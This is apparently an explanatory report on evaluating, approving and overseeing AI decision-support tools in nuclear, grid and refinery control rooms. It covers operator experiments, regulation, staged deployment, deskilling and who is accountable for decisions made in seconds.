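People with the AI worked faster and found the work easier, but they did not recover the plant more often. A buyer should give the recovery result the most weight, because recovering the plant is the tool's purpose. In the hardest scenario, when the alarm flood began, people with the AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the recommended values precisely.

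Abbas and colleagues scaled each measure, averaged it over the three scenarios and compared the groups without significance tests, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The averages also can't show whether the AI helped with the easy faults but hurt with the hard one. The overall grade is puzzling because it is defined by recovery time, which was shorter with the AI. This could be because a few people in the group without the AI were very slow, or because the grade was coded so that a lower number is better.

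Eye tracking showed that some people in the AI group followed only the AI's suggestions, some only the procedures, and some both. Amazu and colleagues saw people turn to the AI mainly when they ran out of time to follow the procedure. Because some people did not use the AI, the experiment measures the effect of offering it, which is what a plant manager can control. Comparing people who chose to use it with those who did not would be misleading, because they may differ in skill.

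The finding on situation awareness is also uncertain. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports better performance and lower workload with the tool, but warns that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on it. SART ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but SPAM scores were significantly lower with the tool.

The SPAM questions might explain that difference. According to Amazu and colleagues, researchers asked most participants which alarm to check first and why an alarm had sounded, but the published questions for the AI group were about what the tool was suggesting and whether the suggestion was clear. The researchers scored the answers themselves, from 1 to 5. Someone in the AI group who could explain the plant but not the suggestion might have got a low score. The result would have been clearer if everyone had answered the same questions and the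 marker had not known which group each answer came from.

Participants' ratings favoured the AI no more than the recovery results did. In each scenario, groups 3 and 4 gave similar ratings to the support they got from the procedures, and both groups' ratings fell by about one point in the hardest scenario.

### Smaller pupils, same pulse

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed physiological data from 41 participants, 21 of whom had the AI tool. Participants with the tool had smaller pupils (about 3.3 mm against 3.5 to 3.6 mm, p = 0.003), which the researchers interpreted as lower mental load. Pulse (p = 0.15), skin temperature (p = 0.63) and the skin's electrical response (p between 0.29 and 0.47, depending on the scenario) did not differ significantly between the groups.

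The evidence on pupils is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the analysis appears to treat repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people. The published statistics imply about 91 measurements, and most people contributed one for each scenario. A rough correction would raise the p-value to about 0.04 if each person's results were moderately alike, and to about 0.09 if they were nearly identical.

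Screen brightness could also have affected pupil size. People with the AI spent more time looking at the suggestion box, and if that part of the screen was brighter, their pupils would have shrunk regardless of workload. The researchers corrected for each person's baseline pupil size, measured before the first critical alarm, but that would not remove an effect that began when people started looking at the suggestions.

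Even if the tool did reduce mental load, the result does not show that people used the spare capacity to check its advice. Lower load and lower awareness could both result from people relying on the tool instead of reasoning for themselves. Testing whether people checked the advice would require a scenario in which the tool was wrong, and the published accounts of the three scenarios do not describe any wrong advice.

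### Effects of repeated use

Most experiments last a few hours, while operators may use a tool for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm.

Comparing people with different histories at the same time separates several effects. In this invented example, all the crews face similar faults in week 10.

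| Crew's history with the tool | Success in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time in week 10 | 90% |
| Has had it since week 1 | 84% |
| Had it until week 9, then lost it | 74% |

The *immediate effect* is the benefit to a new user, here 90 − 80 = 10 points. The *habituation effect* is the change in that benefit with long use, here 84 − 90 = −6 points. Their sum, the *global effect*, is the plant's gain by week 10, which is 4 points rather than the 10 that a one-day test would have shown.

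The *skilling effect* is the performance of crews who have just lost the tool minus that of crews who never had it. Here it is 74 − 80 = −6 points, so these crews would perform worse in an outage than if they had never used the tool. A positive figure would mean using the tool had taught them something.

A benefit that shrinks over time can mean that operators have started either to follow the tool without thinking or to ignore it. The success rates look the same in both cases, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users as well. Early harm that turns into a benefit suggests that operators need more practice before they use the tool on real faults.

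The proposed *stepped double wedge* trial is meant to measure all four effects. Some crews have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some stop using it at different times. With T periods, the design needs at least 2T crews, so a plant with six crews could cover three periods. But with only one crew for each pattern, ordinary differences between crews could hide the effect of the tool. Several plants with the same equipment could pool their crews.

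The paper also shows why switching the tool on and off at random from one decision to the next can give misleading results. The tool has already changed the habits of the people making the unassisted decisions, so those decisions no longer show how people work without it. The comparison of HERA crews who alternated between working with and without Daphne may have had a similar problem, if what they learned with Daphne helped them when they later worked without it.

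Wang and Baiocchi tested their design with equations and simulated behaviour, not with operators. The design assumes yes-or-no decisions and a single recommendation, so it would need to be adapted for a tool that lists several possible causes. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which means a supplier could not update the tool until the last crew had finished.

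## Approving the tool and keeping operators skilled

By October 2026, nuclear plants, refineries and grid operators could buy or were already using several AI support tools. Anyone approving one has to know whether it searches documents, diagnoses live equipment or controls that equipment, because each function can fail in different ways and calls for different evidence.

### What is in use in late 2026

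After a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon (2026) opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August to North American plants that belong to three industry bodies. NIVA answers questions from regulatory guides, standards and technical reports, and finds past events similar to the one a user describes. Both functions search documents, so they need no connection to a plant's instruments or controls. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), a troubleshooting assistant is still in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

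Equipment AI, from the US company Nuclearn, is closer to live diagnosis. It combines sensor trends with work orders, operator logs and procedures so that engineers can tell nuisance alarms from real equipment problems. Nuclearn (2026) claims that several nuclear plants already use it and have significantly improved their alarm response and diagnosis speed, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

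Honeywell sells its Experion Operations Assistant for control rooms. It analyses live plant data, partly with language models, and advises operators on risks to safety and production. Chevron and TotalEnergies tested it in working plants, where it predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead, according to Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant to enhance industrial control room decision-making*. That figure does not show what share of alarms the tool predicted or how many of its predictions were false.

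TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and part of Germany's, has a tool called GridOptions in its control room. *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* (Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster) describes the tool's help as one-way, because it gives operators context and recommendations but does not work through a problem with them.

AI control of reactors is still at the research stage. In February 2026, Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker NVIDIA announced a partnership on PROMETHEUS, a planned demonstration of an autonomous reactor, as POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports.

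The performance claims for Equipment AI and Honeywell's assistant come from product launches, so buyers should ask for independent results. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) is working with Atomic Canyon on benchmarks for nuclear AI, according to ANS's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. Benchmarks would make products easier to compare, but a company that helps write one should not be the only party to run it on its own product.

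### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in critical infrastructure whose failure could endanger people's lives and health, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A tool that operators rely on to detect a loss of cooling could be high-risk even if it only gives advice, while one that only finds documents for planning maintenance probably would not be.

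Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing advice, but Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which would be hard to show for a five-second review.

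These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards were not ready and some countries had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce them. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The EU Council gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the National Law Review reported that the change entered into force on 27 July.

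### Aviation rules in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules to apply the Act's requirements to aviation. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels.

| Level | What the software does | Example for an engine fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses data, with no link to a decision | Stores vibration readings for later study |
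| 1 | Assists a person's analysis or decision | Suggests a cause to the pilots |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Reduces thrust while the pilots watch |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Diverts and lands an aircraft with nobody in the cockpit |

Most of the diagnostic tools covered so far would be at Level 1. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how heavily people rely on the system. It suggests that AI tools approved aviation organisations use in their own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool should be qualified. The same test would be useful in a control room, where an operator without time to check a diagnosis has to rely on it.

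None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

### The US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a strategic plan for AI in 2023 to prepare its own staff. The plan describes levels of autonomy, from software that assists a person's decision to software that decides without human intervention, but sets no requirements for plants. In 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published shared principles for nuclear AI, which take into account both how much a system does on its own and how serious its failure would be.

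The binding requirements come mainly from older rules that do not mention AI. Before changing its equipment or procedures, a plant must assess whether it needs the NRC's prior approval. Only licensed operators may operate the reactor controls. A tool that gives advice fits these rules more easily than one that operates a control. In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so buyers need to check the current text.

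### Guidance from the cyber agencies

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work with its Australian counterpart. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

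They also advise plants to:

- send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way back in
- limit AI control of equipment unless a person is involved
- set performance limits below which the plant returns to non-AI systems
- add the AI's own failures, and ways to work without it, to existing safety procedures.

This guidance is voluntary and does not explain when advice becomes a safety decision. Honeywell's assistant, for example, gives advice but leaves the decision to the operator. A cautious plant manager would still apply the warning to any language-model advice that operators have no time to check.

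### Four steps into service

CISA and its partners recommend starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to realistic systems outside the working plant, and only then to the plant itself. Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric, which sells industrial automation, also recommends gradual introduction in POWER's *Fewer People, Older Assets, Higher Stakes*. Engineers and operators would first review the tool's advice, and later the plant would automate one control loop at a time.

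For a diagnostic tool, a plant could use four steps and agree on the limits for each before starting.

| Step | Evidence needed to continue | Signs that the plant should go back |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Correct or "unknown" answers within the time margin, and few false alarms on normal data | A confident wrong answer on a dangerous event |
| Silent running beside operators | False alarms below the agreed limit, including during start-ups and sensor failures | Accuracy well below the replay results |
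| Advice in low-risk states | Good results there, and simulator tests in which crews catch the tool's errors in emergencies | Crews accept wrong advice or use the tool outside its approved states |
| Wider use, one family of faults at a time | Errors stay within the limit, and crews can still diagnose without the tool | Rising errors, or crews that fail outage drills |

**Replay** should feed the tool old data in the original order, without anything that investigators learned later. The events must not have been in its training data. This is especially hard to ensure for language models, whose training data probably includes many accounts of Three Mile Island. Such a model could identify the stuck valve from those accounts instead of from the plant data. Unpublished events from the plant's own records make a fairer test. Replay can't show what would have happened if the crew had acted differently.

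In **silent running**, the tool receives live data but operators do not see its answers. This is a good way to measure false alarms. If false alarms occur independently and the tool raises none in T days, the true rate could still be as high as 3/T a day, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one a week therefore takes 21 days without a false alarm.

Silent running is much less useful for measuring missed faults. If a serious fault occurs on average once every five years, a six-month trial has only about a 10% chance of including one, so evidence about serious faults has to come mostly from replay and simulators. Whoever establishes the true cause of each fault should do so before seeing the tool's answer.

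**Low-risk advice** could cover faults such as an overheating pump when a spare is available and the crew have hours to respond. Good results on such faults are weak evidence of how the tool will perform in emergencies, so the joint tests described in the previous section need to come before wider use. The screen should also show which plant states the approval covers, since a worried crew may otherwise consult the tool in an emergency it isn't approved for.

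### Deciding when to withdraw the tool

Once the tool is in service, the plant needs a rule for distinguishing a chance run of errors from a real decline in accuracy. For example, a plant that approved a tool that was right 90% of the time could return it to silent running if 5 or more of 20 diagnoses prove wrong once the actual faults are confirmed.

| Tool's true accuracy | Chance of withdrawing it after 20 diagnoses |
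|---|---|
| 90%, as approved | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |

The rule rarely leads engineers to withdraw a good tool, but it often misses a moderate decline. A plant with 20 confirmed faults a year would also wait a year for the result. Engineers should also watch for earlier signs, such as readings outside the range of the training data or a growing share of "unknown" answers. They should suspend the tool while they investigate any confident wrong diagnosis that could have led to a serious accident.

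### Checks after a model or plant change

A new pump, a recalibrated sensor or a different operating mode can make an old model wrong. So can a software change, such as a retrained classifier, a new language model, a reworded prompt or an updated set of documents.

After any of these, engineers should rerun a fixed set of past events and compare the old and new versions case by case. If an update corrects eight diagnoses out of 200 but breaks five that were previously correct, average accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, but operators may still trust the tool on those five faults because it handled them well before. Engineers should either fix the five errors or warn the crews, then run the new version alongside the old one without showing operators its output. After a change to the plant, some old events may no longer be valid tests, and engineers will need new simulated ones.

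A supplier that updates its model remotely can invalidate the tool's approval without the plant knowing. The contract should let the plant refuse an update, return to the previous version and switch off individual AI features. CISA and its partners also want suppliers to tell customers about any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice.

### How operators lose the skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks designers could not automate. Operators keep their skills by using them, but software that handles routine problems takes away that practice while leaving operators to handle the unusual problems. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned from manual operation, which later generations will not have. That could soon matter in the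 power industry, where Wafi expects about 40% of plant operators to retire by the end of the decade.

Operators can quickly lose practice at diagnosing faults when a tool does it for them. If a plant has 30 faults a year and six crews, each crew diagnoses about five. If a tool then diagnoses 90% of them before the crew starts, each crew diagnoses only about one fault unaided every two years.

Some evidence from aviation suggests that this kind of skill is vulnerable. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying had held up fairly well, even though many rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Diagnosing a plant fault is more like those mental tasks than like hand-flying.

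A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The two periods were only a few months apart. But the researchers did not randomise the examinations, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen also differs from diagnosing a fault in a plant, so the loss may not be the same size in control rooms.

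### Practice without the tool

The cheapest way to keep crews in practice is to have them diagnose real, non-urgent faults and record their answer before the tool shows its own. In the example above, this would restore most of the five unaided diagnoses a year. It would also give the plant an ongoing record of how well the crews and the tool each perform alone.

Operators need a simulator to practise handling serious faults. But Bainbridge observed that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general methods as well as responses to particular failures. For example, crews could practise comparing the flows into and out of a tank, or choosing the check that best distinguishes between two possible causes. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to verify AI output against other evidence, including their own senses and separate vibration, temperature or voltage readings.

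AI may make such training easier to prepare. Nuclearn is working with GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear simulators, on software that lets instructors write scenarios in ordinary language and summarises how trainees performed. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. If one company's software helps write the exercises, assesses the crew and advises them at work, it could miss the same kind of fault in all three roles. Instructors should write some scenarios without the software and keep them out of the decision-support tool's training data.

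*Tool-outage drills* test whether a crew can continue when the tool fails during an event. The screen might go blank, or it might freeze on an old diagnosis, which is harder to notice. Instructors should measure how long the crew takes to spot the failure and whether they recover the plant within the time margin.

To detect a loss of skill, the plant needs a baseline from before crews began using the tool. The last good opportunity to get one is during silent running, when the plant can test every crew in the simulator without the tool's assistance. US nuclear plants already give licensed operators an annual operating test, so they could add tool-outage drills to that programme.

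If crews can no longer recover from faults in time without the tool, managers should retrain them. Until the retraining works, managers should provide a reliable backup or restrict operation whenever the tool is unavailable, as they would for other safety equipment the plant depends on.

### Who answers for a decision made in seconds

CISA and its partners hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but that principle doesn't specify which humans. Toolmakers often assign that responsibility to the operator. According to AVweb, Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit assistant helps crews compare options, said "The pilot remains the decision-maker". That is reasonable when a pilot has ten minutes to choose an airport, but much less convincing when the pilot has four seconds to accept or reject a diagnosis.

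The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Three Mile Island is one of her examples. A support tool could create the same problem if operators have to click to approve its recommendations without time to consider them.

It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have changed. For example, if a tool wrongly recommends closing a cooling valve, an operator who needs 60 seconds to check the advice but has only eight cannot check it in time.

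| Party | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The eight seconds | Ignoring an obvious contradiction or breaking a clear rule |
| Plant management | Time allowed, staffing and training | Requiring a check that nobody could complete |
| Toolmaker | Design, testing and warnings | Known errors that it failed to fix or disclose |
| Approving body | The evidence it accepted | Approving the arrangement without asking whether the check was possible |

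Operators would still be responsible for checks they had time to make, which weakens the objection that they might become careless if they expect others to take the blame. If the same operator had ten minutes and never looked at the flow meter, much more of the responsibility would be theirs.

Investigators need good records to make this distinction. The log should show what was on the screen and when, how much time remained, which version of the tool was running, and whether a person or the software started the action. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs so nobody mistakes its actions for an operator's.

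International nuclear liability conventions generally make the company operating a plant liable to the public for a nuclear accident, whoever caused it. In other industries, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people injured by defective software claim against its maker, if the product was placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Neither rule determines whether an employer may discipline the individual operator.

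According to Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, aviation professionals surveyed for EASA in 2024 and 2025 accepted AI for analysis and assistance but wanted clear rules on responsibility and human intervention. EASA now suggests that regulators ask applicants whether people can realistically perform their role in abnormal conditions and, for advanced automation, who remains responsible. A plant can answer the first question with the time budget described earlier. If slower crews cannot finish the check in the time available, a named manager should be accountable for either changing the design or approving the action as automatic.
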